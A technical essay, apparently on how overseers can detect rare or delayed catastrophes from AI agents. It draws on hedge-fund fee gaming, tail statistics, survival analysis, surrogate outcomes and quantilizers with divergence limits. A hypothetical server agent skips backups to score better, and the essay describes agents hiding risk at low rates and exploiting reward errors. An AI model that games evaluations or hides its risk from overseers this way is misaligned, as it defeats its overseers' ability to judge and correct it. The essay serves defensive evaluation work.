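Investors in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, have long faced this problem. They often have to judge a manager's skill from the fund's returns alone. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) calculates how much a manager without skill can earn by taking on the risk of rare large losses. The working paper behind it, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), uses the example of a manager named Oz, who starts with $100 million and charges the customary fees of 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above a benchmark.

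1. Oz sells about 111 options. Each obliges the fund to pay $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The market puts the chance at 10%, so each option sells for $100,000.
2. The fund now holds about $111 million, enough to honour every option. Oz puts it all into government bills that pay 4%.
3. With probability 90% the event doesn't happen. The fund then ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5% before fees and 11.2% after them.
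4. With probability 10% the event happens. The fund pays out $111 million and leaves its investors with about $4.5 million.

Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a crash, in which case nobody finds out. His expected fees over that time exceed $19 million.

The scheme can copy any record of returns above a benchmark. To multiply a fund by x relative to the benchmark, the manager sells options at a price of v = 1 − 1/x for each dollar the options might pay out. A fund of w dollars can back w/(1 − v) = xw dollars of possible payouts. If the options expire unused, the fund has grown by a factor of x, and otherwise nothing is left. The chance of survival is at least 1/x, so at fair prices the expected growth factor is x × 1/x = 1, which means no expected gain. A manager who imitates excess returns of 10% a year survives ten years with probability 1.1⁻¹⁰, or 38.6%, without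 knowing how a skilled manager would earn them. The server agent makes the same trade when it gains nine points on every ticket in exchange for nine more points of expected loss.

Delaying the manager's bonus still leaves a large expected reward for no skill. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that earns 5% from safe bonds and a faked 10% on top. If the fees are paid every year, the unskilled manager can expect more than $40 million over ten years. If the 20% bonus is instead paid only at the end, it comes to $43.3 million if the fund survives. The working paper calls this the expected bonus, but the formula leaves out the 38.6% chance of survival. Including it reduces the expected bonus to about $16.7 million, which the manager receives in addition to annual management fees. A clawback, which lets investors reclaim earlier bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect as delaying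 them.

Making managers invest their own money doesn't deter those who care only about expected wealth either, because the gamble is fair and leaves the expected value of their stake unchanged. Managers who dislike risk can spread their risk by running several funds with independent gambles.

Any enforceable penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose that, to make the penalty enforceable, the manager must deposit an amount δ, which is forfeited if the fund crashes. Let X be the total growth factor of the excess returns and φ the fee. A skilled manager could have turned the deposit into δX by investing it privately, and so accepts the contract only if φ > δ(X − 1). An unskilled manager collects the fee with probability 1/X and loses the deposit otherwise, and so accepts if φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives the same condition,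 φ > δ(X − 1).

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, and that managers can still game postponed bonuses and clawbacks unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. A later paper, *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, is more optimistic and proposes long-term contracts that shift the pay dates according to performance. An overseer of AI agents can check the log of an agent's actions, as an investor can check a manager's positions. An investor who saw Oz's account would notice the options at once, and an overseer who read the server agent's log would see that it was skipping its backups.

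### Capital Decimation Partners

A record of this kind can look excellent for years. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) calculated how a hypothetical fund he called Capital Decimation Partners would have performed at real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |
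| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio (return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility) | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund only sold put options, which oblige the seller to pay if the index falls below an agreed level, here about 7% below its value at the time of sale. In most months the index stays above that level and the fund keeps what buyers paid for the options. In August and September 1998, when Russia's debt default disrupted markets, the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. It gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and ended the year up 87.3%, so an investor could easily have taken the episode as proof that the fund was well managed.

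Lo also shows why a list of positions may not reveal the risk. A second version of the fund trades ordinary shares instead of selling options, in amounts that reproduce the gains and losses of a put option. In one week, as one stock's price fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 to 33,013 shares. Anyone reading the weekly report would probably see a manager who buys when prices are low. To recognise the danger, an investor has to work out how the positions respond to prices, and the fund trades 500 securities this way. Agent logs are similarly hard to interpret when each step is harmless on its own but the steps together are dangerous.

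### Choosing the best of many agents

Selection can produce the same result without anyone intending it, if operators test many agents and keep the one with the best record. Lo shows the basic effect with funds that have no skill and whose measured performance varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of five such funds scores 1.16, and the best of 30 scores 2.04.

This kind of luck is harmless if the winner is no more dangerous than the others. Selection does more damage when taking more risk improves ordinary performance. Suppose an operator tries out 20 server agents, each with a true mean of 99. Nineteen are like the baseline, and one scores 109 on ordinary tickets but has the higher catastrophe rate. After 1,000 tickets each, the dangerous agent has the highest average about 90% of the time, whereas a random choice would pick it only 5% of the time. Even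 after 30,000 tickets each, it has the highest average about 42% of the time, because its lead on ordinary tickets outweighs as many as two catastrophes.

A short trial favours dangerous agents only if they score higher on ordinary tickets. If they score no higher, the trial fails to screen them out but doesn't favour them. When agents have equal true means, the riskier ones must score higher on ordinary tickets to offset their larger expected loss from catastrophes. When agents differ in quality, whether the riskier ones score higher is an empirical question, though shortcuts such as skipping backups or using a stray token save time on ordinary tasks and create risk. An agent could also conceivably conceal its risk deliberately, as recent work finds that models can take chosen actions at low rates.

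Missing records also hide risk. Lo notes that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed, so most make the industry look better than it was. An operator who drops an agent from the comparison after an accident creates the same bias.

Dividing the work among several agents with good records may not spread the risk much. In Lo's model, the returns of two funds are unrelated except during a rare shock that hits both at once. If the shock has a 1 in 1,000 chance per period and ten times the variance of each fund's own fluctuations, the correlation is below 1% over the whole record but about 91% during the shock. Copies of one model could likewise look independent until something triggers a flaw they share.

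### Comparing the tails instead

If the average hides the danger, an overseer might compare the worst results directly. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the mean is the wrong summary when losses have a long tail, and that safety research has to bound the worst outcomes. Working alone, Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that four included worst-case or adversarial results.

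Two common statistics describe the lowest scores in a record. The 1% *quantile* is the score that only 1% of tickets fall below. In finance, the corresponding loss is called Value-at-Risk. *Expected shortfall*, or CVaR, is the average score of a chosen fraction of the worst tickets, here also 1%. The table assumes that ordinary scores follow a normal distribution.

| | Baseline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
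| True 1% quantile | 53 | 62 |
| True expected shortfall at 1% | −53 | −944 |
| Typical expected shortfall in 1,000 tickets without a catastrophe | 47 | 56 |

The agent's quantile is nine points better than the baseline's, and more data won't change that. Catastrophes make up only a hundredth of the agent's worst 1% of results, and a quantile doesn't measure how bad the results below it are. To detect the catastrophes, the overseer would have to choose a quantile beyond 1 in 10,000, without knowing in advance that they start there, and would then need tens of thousands of tickets to estimate it. Lo makes the same point with a much more common event, one that happens in 5% of years. Estimating its probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

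Analysts often avoid waiting for rare events by assuming that outcomes are normally distributed and calculating the tail from the mean and standard deviation. For an agent with a clean record, this method places a catastrophe 5,000 standard deviations below the average, which gives it a probability of practically zero. Lo warns that hedge-fund returns are far from normal and contain many more rare events than the method predicts.

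Expected shortfall improves on the mean in that it separates the two systems by about 890 points, a gap that the agent's better ordinary score barely reduces. But in a record without a catastrophe, the worst 1% consists of ordinary bad tickets, and the agent again looks better by nine points. The number of tickets required hardly changes either, because concentrating on the worst 1% multiplies both the contribution of each catastrophe and the standard error by a hundred. The overseer needs about 86,000 tickets per arm to detect the difference with 80% power, slightly more than for counting catastrophes.

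The earlier bound on false alarms and misses also holds for every other statistic, so 1,000 tickets aren't enough to reliably distinguish the dangerous agent from one that scores just as well on ordinary tickets but has the baseline's catastrophe rate.

Estimating expected shortfall also requires a cap on losses, because expected shortfall is an average. A flaw that adds a loss of 10/ε with probability ε lowers the 1% expected shortfall by about 1,000 points however small ε is, but when ε is small, a short record will almost never contain such a loss. Quantiles avoid this problem only because they ignore the size of the losses beyond them. To estimate expected shortfall with fewer episodes, an overseer has to sample tail episodes more often than they occur in ordinary use, then correct for the oversampling.

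## How long to watch when harm is delayed

The sample sizes so far are valid only if catastrophes appear while the overseer is still recording. *Latency* is the time between an action and the harm it causes. Let p be the probability that a ticket eventually leads to a catastrophe, and let F(H) be the share of those catastrophes that appear within H days. An overseer who follows each ticket for H days observes catastrophes at the rate p·F(H) instead of p.

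If latency has the same distribution in both arms, both observed rates are multiplied by F(H). This multiplies the numerator of the two-arm formula by F(H) and the denominator by F(H)², so the required number of episodes grows as 1/F(H).

Suppose the server agent's catastrophes have an exponential latency with a mean of 90 days, so that F(H) = 1 − e^(−H/90) and 28% of them appear within 30 days. With a 30-day watch, the test against a known baseline rate then requires about 106,000 tickets, up from 30,000 without delay, and the two-arm comparison requires about 296,000 per arm, up from 84,000. The table compares this latency with one that has the same mean but consists of a fixed 60 days plus an exponential wait with a mean of 30 days.

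| Days each ticket is followed | Exponential latency: share of harms seen | Tickets needed | No harm before day 60: share of harms seen | Tickets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 401,000 | 0% | no number is enough |
| 30 | 28% | 106,000 | 0% | no number is enough |
| 90 | 63% | 47,000 | 63% | 47,000 |
| 180 | 86% | 35,000 | 98% | 31,000 |

When F(H) is zero, the earlier bound on false alarms and misses, α + β ≥ (1 − pF(H))^n, becomes α + β ≥ 1 for every n. An overseer could then do as well by raising the alarm at random. For example, if an agent forgets to set up renewal of a 60-day security certificate, the harm begins only when the certificate expires, so following a billion tickets for a month each would not reveal it.

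Delay also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If 30,000 tickets are each followed for 30 days and none shows harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of harms that appear within 30 days. The bound for all harms is 3/(n·F(H)), where n is the number of tickets and F(H) is the share of harms that appear within the follow-up period H. Here that is about 1 in 2,800, and it holds only if the assumed latency is right.

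### Many short episodes or one long one

Harm can also come late within an episode. Suppose a task takes 10,000 steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A full episode then has about a 1% chance of catastrophe, while a test that stops after 100 steps has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The *hazard* is the probability of harm at the next step, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is constant, as in this example, 100 short tests give the same chance of seeing a catastrophe as one full episode. An 80% chance of seeing at least one requires about 161 full episodes or 16,100 short tests, or about 1.6 million steps either way.

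Reliability engineers make the same exchange when they test many devices for a short time. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) explains that if the hazard is constant, the total time on test contains all the information about the failure rate, no matter how the hours are divided among the devices. Schenkelberg (2017) complains that people forget the hazard must be constant. Adding a second device to a 1,000-hour test doesn't show how either device would behave in its second thousand hours.

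If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the step number, and the risk of a full episode is still 1%, the risk up to step t is 1% × (t/10,000)², which is one in a million at step 100. The overseer then needs 1.6 million short tests, or 161 million steps, while 161 full episodes are still enough. If the hazard is zero until step 9,000, short tests never find the harm. A falling hazard is less of a problem, because short tests then overestimate the risk of the later steps. NASA (2023) treats the failure rate from a life test as an upper bound when the true rate is decreasing. Replaying user traffic one reply at a time is an extreme case of a short test.

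Research on whether agents have a constant hazard mostly concerns ordinary failures. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time explained how success fell with task length, though he called the results merely suggestive. He later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates by task length can't settle whether the hazard is constant or declines. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are much riskier than others, the combined curve looks as if the hazard were falling.

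Repeated runs provide better evidence on whether the hazard rises during a task. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task succeeds less often. In Zhao's model, the two one-hour runs are as hard as a single task of 2^(1/k) hours, where k is above 1 for a rising hazard. Zhao applied this model to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the first data release, the estimates indicated a rising hazard for all five frontier models. At the median estimate, two one-hour runs were as hard as one task of about 80 minutes. In the second release, the estimates indicated a rising hazard for only three of the five models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches. The result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.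 Interpreting the estimates as a rising hazard also assumes that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task.

Tests of unsafe behaviour show more directly how much an early cutoff can miss. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns between an automated attacker and an agent. In the long-horizon instability category, the unsafe rate was 62.9% with the four-turn limit and 80.0% with the ten-turn limit. A constant hazard that produced 62.9% in four turns would produce about 92% in ten, so the increase isn't evidence of a rising hazard.

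There is reason to expect late hazards even without an attacker. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, found that in ordinary use, agents running GPT-5.5 broke a safety constraint from many turns earlier 11.5% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Long-running agents compress their history to save space, which can drop a safety instruction that hasn't yet mattered. A test that ends before the first compression can't detect this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an accelerating hazard and advises operators to plan for less than a constant rate would predict.

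A falling hazard doesn't guarantee long-run safety. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation becomes practically certain if the hazards at successive steps stay above some sequence whose sum is infinite. A hazard proportional to 1/t falls towards zero but still meets this condition.

### Counting tickets that are still open

Operators open tickets on different days, so on any given date they have followed some for months and others for hours. A ticket with no harm so far is *censored*, meaning that any harm from it would come after the period observed. Counting it as safe understates the harm rate, and ignoring it until it reaches a fixed age wastes information. *Survival analysis* uses each ticket for as long as it has been followed. At each age, the estimated hazard is the number of harms at that age divided by the number of tickets still under observation.

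Suppose the operator opens 1,000 tickets a day, latency is exponentially distributed with a mean of 90 days, and the comparison needs as many observed harms as 30,000 tickets would produce without delay. If the operator follows each ticket for a fixed 30 days, this takes 136 days, with 106 to open the tickets and 30 to follow the last of them. If the operator instead counts every harm as it appears, it takes 85 days. By then, about 35% of the harms from the 85,000 tickets have appeared.

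This works only if tickets leave observation for reasons unrelated to their risk. If customers with failing servers cancel their contracts before the final breakdown, the worst cases disappear from the record.

The usual way to compare two arms with such data is the log-rank test, whose power depends on the number of harms rather than the number of tickets. David Schoenfeld's formula of 1983, which the CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* reproduces for two-sided tests, gives the number of harms required as

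d = (z_a + z_b)² / (q(1 − q)(ln HR)²),

where q is the share of episodes in one arm and HR is the *hazard ratio*, the agent's hazard divided by the baseline's. For a doubled hazard, equal arms, a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% power, d is about 52, close to the 56 from the earlier formula. If the baseline handles only a tenth of the episodes, the requirement rises to 143. For a hazard ratio of ten the formula gives five harms, which is too few. An exact test would need all five to fall on the agent, and that happens only 62% of the time.

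The planner calculates the number of episodes needed by dividing the number of harms needed by the probability of seeing a harm in one episode. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models for Recurrent Event Endpoints* does this for a trial in which patients join over three years and the last to join are followed for another year. The trial needs 1,156 deaths or hospitalisations, and 54% of patients are expected to have one in that time, so it needs about 2,140 patients. For a server agent twice as dangerous as its baseline, the overseer needs 3.5 million tickets in total to see 52 catastrophes, or 12 million if the overseer stops following each ticket after 30 days.

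Schoenfeld's formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant. If the agent's extra harms come late, the early harms are about equally common in both arms and dilute the difference. *An approach to trial design and analysis in the era of non-proportional hazards* calculates how many events are needed for a joint test that also checks for a changing ratio. When the ratio is constant, this test needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test (613 instead of 509 in one example).

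### Early measurements in place of late harm

An overseer who can't wait for a harm to appear can measure a *surrogate outcome*, an earlier result that predicts the harm. For a backup, this could be the result of a test restore on the day after the ticket closes. Suppose the baseline leaves an unusable backup on 1 ticket in 2,000 and the agent on 1 in 200, and 1 unusable backup in 50 eventually causes a customer to lose its database. These figures give the familiar catastrophe rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Comparing failed restores takes about 1,700 tickets per arm and one day of follow-up, instead of 84,000 tickets per arm and months of waiting.

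The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 when such a substitution is valid. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists his four criteria, here in terms of the server example:

1. The choice between agent and baseline affects the catastrophe rate.
2. It affects the rate of failed restores.
3. Failed restores predict catastrophes.
4. Among tickets with the same restore result, the catastrophe rate doesn't depend on who handled them.

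The fourth is the hardest to meet. It fails if the agent makes good backups but sometimes deletes the volume that holds them, as happened at PocketOS. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that it can also fail without such a second path to harm, if the surrogate and the harm have an unmeasured common cause. For instance, neglected servers may have both more failed restores and more broken disks. In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the real outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The best-known example is drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

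Several early measurements together may capture more of the paths to harm than one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a prediction of the late outcome. The overseer first fits a model that predicts eventual losses from the early measurements, using an older record that contains both. The model then predicts a loss for every ticket in the new comparison, and the difference between the two arms' average predictions estimates the difference in true losses. The older record doesn't have to show who handled each ticket, so it can combine many firms and years.

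The method requires three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among tickets of the same kind, assignment to an arm is unrelated to risk, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's fourth criterion. *Comparability* means the same early measurements predict the same losses in the old record and the new comparison. If technicians used to notice and repair bad backups but no longer check them, the old figure of 1 loss in 50 will be too low. Athey and colleagues prove that violations of these assumptions can't be detected from the two data sets. If losses have no limit and surrogacy may fail, no size of effect can be ruled out from the data. A cap on the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogates restores a usable bound, as a cap on losses did for the average score.

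Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, whose true effect they knew from a nine-year randomised trial. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They predicted this effect from early outcomes, with a model fitted to data from three other places.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (standard error) | Effect on employment so far |
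|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (0.3) | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 (0.3) | 8.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 (0.5) | 11.0 |
| 6 | 6.1 (0.6) | 11.7 |

The estimate from six quarters of data was nearly right, while projecting the effect so far would have given an estimate almost twice as large. But the one-quarter estimate was off by about 18 of its own standard errors, because a standard error doesn't include the error from a false assumption. Without the nine-year result, nobody could have told from these estimates that one quarter was too short and six were enough.

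Online platforms must decide how long to run an experiment thousands of times a year. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the long term*, report on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, whose experiments typically last between three days and three months. The participants agreed that effects rarely change sign later. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality rules from the feed ranking for a random group of users, and the group's activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

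This record is less reassuring for catastrophes because the platforms measured averages of frequent events. The participants said the early version of an outcome can predict poorly when events are infrequent and happen only once. Teams also stop clearly harmful experiments early, so there is less evidence on how well surrogates predict harm. When the harm is rare, estimating its link to the surrogate also takes a lot of data. If 1 in 50 unusable backups leads to a catastrophe, estimating that risk from 20 catastrophes takes about 1,000 unusable backups, which the baseline produces in two million tickets. A surrogate therefore saves the most data when one estimate of the link can be reused in many comparisons.

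### Tracing a late harm to one arm

A long horizon gives other events time to affect the outcome. If the agent misconfigures a backup in March, a technician edits it in July and the database fails in October, an investigator may not be able to tell who caused the loss. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes this attribution problem for long-running agents in general. A randomised comparison can avoid judging individual cases by counting every loss against the arm that handled the ticket. Unrelated losses then affect both arms equally on average, so they add noise to the difference but don't bias it.

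Because of this noise, lengthening the horizon can eventually reduce power. If unrelated disasters strike each ticket's server at a rate of one in a million per day, and latency is exponential as before, the two-arm comparison needs 866,000 tickets per arm at a 30-day horizon, 477,000 at 90 days, 465,000 at 180 days and 662,000 at a year. The best horizon is about 130 days. Watching longer captures few additional harms from the agent, while unrelated disasters keep accumulating.

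If the two systems share an environment, the comparison is also biased, because the agent may change a common configuration that later makes one of the baseline's tickets fail. Suppose a share s of each arm's harms is recorded in the other arm. The observed difference is then (1 − 2s)(p1 − p0), and with equal arms the number of tickets required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2s)². With s = 1/4, the comparison needs four times as many tickets, or 336,000 per arm. If a damaged server fails during whichever ticket comes next, and each arm handles half the tickets, s is 1/2 and the difference disappears.

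To prevent this, the operator can assign each customer, with its own servers, to one arm for the entire trial. Grouping tickets this way reduces the effective sample size.

Updates also complicate long watches. Sigerson and colleagues note that the treatment keeps changing in many long experiments, so the result describes a sequence of versions. If an operator replaces the agent's model every two months and harms take three months on average to appear, most harms come from a model no longer in use. The operator should record the model version with each ticket and treat evidence from old versions as relevant only where the fault could have survived the update.

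### Choosing the horizon

The operator can choose H in five steps.

1. List the ways in which the agent could cause a catastrophe, along with the event that would reveal each one, such as a disk failure, an expiring certificate or an annual audit.
2. Estimate the earliest date and the latency distribution for each. Past incidents help, but they make latency look too short, because the slowest harms haven't appeared yet.
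3. Rule out any horizon for which F(H) is zero for a harm that matters.
4. Among the rest, minimise the total time N/(r·F(H)) + H, where N is the number of tickets needed without delay and r is the number opened per day. With N = 30,000, r = 1,000 and a mean latency of 90 days, the best horizon is 51 days. The test then takes 69,000 tickets and 120 days. If unrelated harms are common, N must include the noise they add.
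5. Repeat the calculation with a longer latency. If the mean is really 180 days, the test in step 4 has only about 51% power instead of 80%, so an operator who considers that plausible should follow the tickets for longer.

When the delay before harm appears is unknown, no observation period of H days gives a limit on all harms. The operator can still report a limit on harms that appear within H days, and should keep recording after the test ends. The operator can sometimes bring forward the event that would reveal the harm, for example by restoring every backup the next day or setting a test server's clock ahead to the date its certificates expire.

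When nobody can make a harm appear sooner, the operator can still limit how many accumulate unseen by giving the agent fewer tickets. If one ticket in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe that takes a year to appear, an agent handling 1,000 tickets a day will have set about 36 catastrophes in motion before the first one comes to light. At 50 tickets a day, the number is about two.

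## What staying close to the baseline guarantees without testing

An operator who can't wait to observe rare or late harms can restrict the agent's choices instead. If the agent never makes any action much more likely than the baseline does, it can't make any harm much more likely either. This limit applies before the agent handles its first ticket. It also needs no evaluation horizon, because it covers an action whether the harm follows in nine seconds or a year.

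### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an agent design on this idea and called it a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* describes a quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions the baseline might take by how well it expects them to turn out, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. In the server example with q = 0.1, the operator could draw 1,000 maintenance plans from the baseline, rank them by expected score, and carry out one chosen at random from the best 100.

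Let B(x) be the probability that the baseline takes action x, and P(x) the probability that the agent does. A quantilizer divides the baseline's probabilities by q within the top fraction and sets the rest to zero, so P(x) is never more than B(x)/q. Adding up over the set H of all actions that cause a certain harm gives

p1 = Σ P(x) ≤ Σ B(x)/q = p0/q, with both sums over x in H,

where p0 and p1 are the harm rates of the baseline and the agent. If an action causes harm only sometimes, its terms on both sides get the same weight and the inequality still holds. Weighting by the size of the loss gives the same limit for expected loss.

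With a baseline rate of 1 in 100,000 and q = 0.1, the agent's catastrophe rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The dangerous agent in the earlier sections had this same rate, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that agent, which took 30,000 tickets to detect. A quantilizer reaches this limit if all the catastrophic plans rank in the top tenth, which could happen if skipping a backup makes a plan look faster.

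A larger q is safer but performs worse. Suppose ordinary scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, all of that variation comes from the choice of plan, and the agent can predict it perfectly. Choosing from the top tenth would then raise the average ordinary score to 135. Choosing from the top half would raise it only to 116, with a catastrophe rate of at most 1 in 50,000.

No other method with the same guarantee scores higher than a quantilizer, which gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap B(x)/q allows before moving down the ranking. A method that exceeded the cap for even one action would lose the guarantee, since that action could be the catastrophic one.

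A simpler method draws n plans from the baseline and carries out the best. It can only choose a catastrophic plan if one is among the n draws, so its harm rate is at most n times the baseline's. For ten draws this limit is again 1 in 10,000, and it rises as n grows. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) considers a system that also discards any option a safety filter rejects. If 1% of draws are unsafe options that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe option 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500.

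### Why the factors multiply

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limits on individual decisions multiply, so the overall limit weakens with each decision. If the agent may at most double the probability of each choice, it can make a particular sequence of 20 choices 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A sequence that the baseline would follow once in a million episodes can then become almost certain. Keeping the overall factor at 10 would require a limit of 10^(1/20), or about 1.12, per decision. The agent would then choose from the top 89% of actions each time, which is barely different from imitating the baseline.

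The factors multiply only when the harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a single command causes the harm, and the baseline issues it with probability at most r at each decision, whatever has happened before. If those probabilities double, the harm rate over 20 decisions is at most 40r, twice the baseline's limit of 20r. The danger comes from sequences of choices, such as finding a stray token, testing what it can do and then using it on a production volume.

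An operator can avoid the multiplication within a ticket by treating the whole ticket as one decision and choosing among complete plans. This requires a baseline that can produce complete plans in advance, which is hard when each step depends on what the server returned after the previous one. Harms that build up over several tickets remain a problem, because a factor of 10 on each of six tickets still multiplies to a factor of a million.

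### A limit on the average divergence

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly limit an average instead. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the agent from the baseline is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/B(x)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the baseline's, measured in nats. Training usually maximizes reward minus β times this divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under this objective is proportional to B(x)·exp(R(x)/β), where B(x) is the baseline's probability of action x and R(x) is the reward. Each additional β of reward therefore multiplies an action's relative probability by about 2.7, with no cap on the total factor.

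An average of ratios can hide one enormous ratio, much as an average score can hide a catastrophe. The cheapest way to raise a harm rate from p0 to p1 is to multiply the probability of every harmful action by p1/p0 and lower all the others slightly. This costs

D = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

Suppose the harm has a probability of one in a million under the baseline and the divergence limit is 0.01 nats. The highest harm rate the limit allows, p1, is then 0.00157, or about 1.6 in 1,000. This is almost 1,600 times the baseline rate, even though the divergence looks negligible. At this value of p1, the first term is 0.0116 and the second is −0.0016, which add up to the limit.

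The table compares a limit on the average with a limit of the same size on the logarithm of every single ratio.

| Limit in nats | On every ratio, baseline 1 in 100,000 | On the average, baseline 1 in 100,000 | On the average, baseline 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 in 100,000 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 640 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 84 |
| 2.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 |

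The last row corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 0.1, whose KL divergence from the baseline is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The quantilizer can cause a catastrophe on at most 1 in 10,000 tickets, but another agent with the same average divergence could cause one on every fourth ticket. Making the baseline's harms ten times rarer lowers the catastrophe rate that a given divergence allows by less than a third. To guarantee the quantilizer's limit by restricting only the average divergence, the operator would have to hold it to 0.00014 nats.

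These figures are worst cases. An agent with a KL limit has no reason to use its allowed divergence to make harm more likely unless the harm, or something that leads to it, earns reward.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine when such an agent does have a reason. They split the training reward into true utility and error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the baseline and no more true utility. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

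In their proof, they raise the total probability of outcomes with a reward above some level t to c/t. This increases the average reward by about c or more, and the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose rewards above t have probability 1/t³ under the baseline. Raising the probability of rewards above one million to 1 in 10,000 increases the average by about 150 and adds 0.003 nats of divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above one billion to 1 in 10 million increases the average by the same amount but adds less than 0.00001 nats. In the second case, the agent behaves like the baseline in practically every episode that an overseer could observe. Similarly, the flawed agent that loses 10/ε points with probability ε lowers its average by 10 points, however rare the loss is.

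Light-tailed errors are less harmful. If they are also independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy reaches arbitrarily high true utility as the developer loosens the penalty. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two open reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. A search for texts with extreme scores found only ones that would raise the reward slightly while moving the policy very far from the baseline. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 0.03 to the reward at a divergence of 13.35 nats.

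This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart only in those two models. Kwa and colleagues couldn't search all possible texts, and they think real errors probably depend on utility. They also point out that many other policies achieve high reward, so training won't necessarily find the ones in their proof, and that bounding the reward rules those policies out. But a bound can create a new error. For example, a trading agent whose rewards are clipped has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

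In a later reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL limit with a limit on the *Rényi divergence*, which has an adjustable order α and penalises large ratios more as α rises. At α = 1 it equals the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. They prove that for any α above 1, a fixed limit keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though this class excludes the power law in the example above. The best policy multiplies each action's baseline probability by the amount its reward exceeds a threshold, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). As α goes to infinity, this exponent goes to zero, so every action above the threshold gets the same multiplier and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

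In experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, using divergences of higher order than KL reduced the inflation of extreme rewards, but bounding the harm rate requires a separate result. Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the *chi-squared divergence*, the baseline's average of (P(x)/B(x) − 1)², which corresponds to α = 2, keeps the agent's harm rate within √(χ²·p0(1 − p0)) of the baseline's rate, p0. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9, which alone would guarantee a catastrophe rate of at most about 1 in 100. The corresponding limit is 1 in 4 from its KL divergence and 1 in 10,000 from its largest ratio. Wachi and colleagues stress that even a divergence of zero leaves whatever harm the baseline already causes.

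### When the baseline is only an imitation

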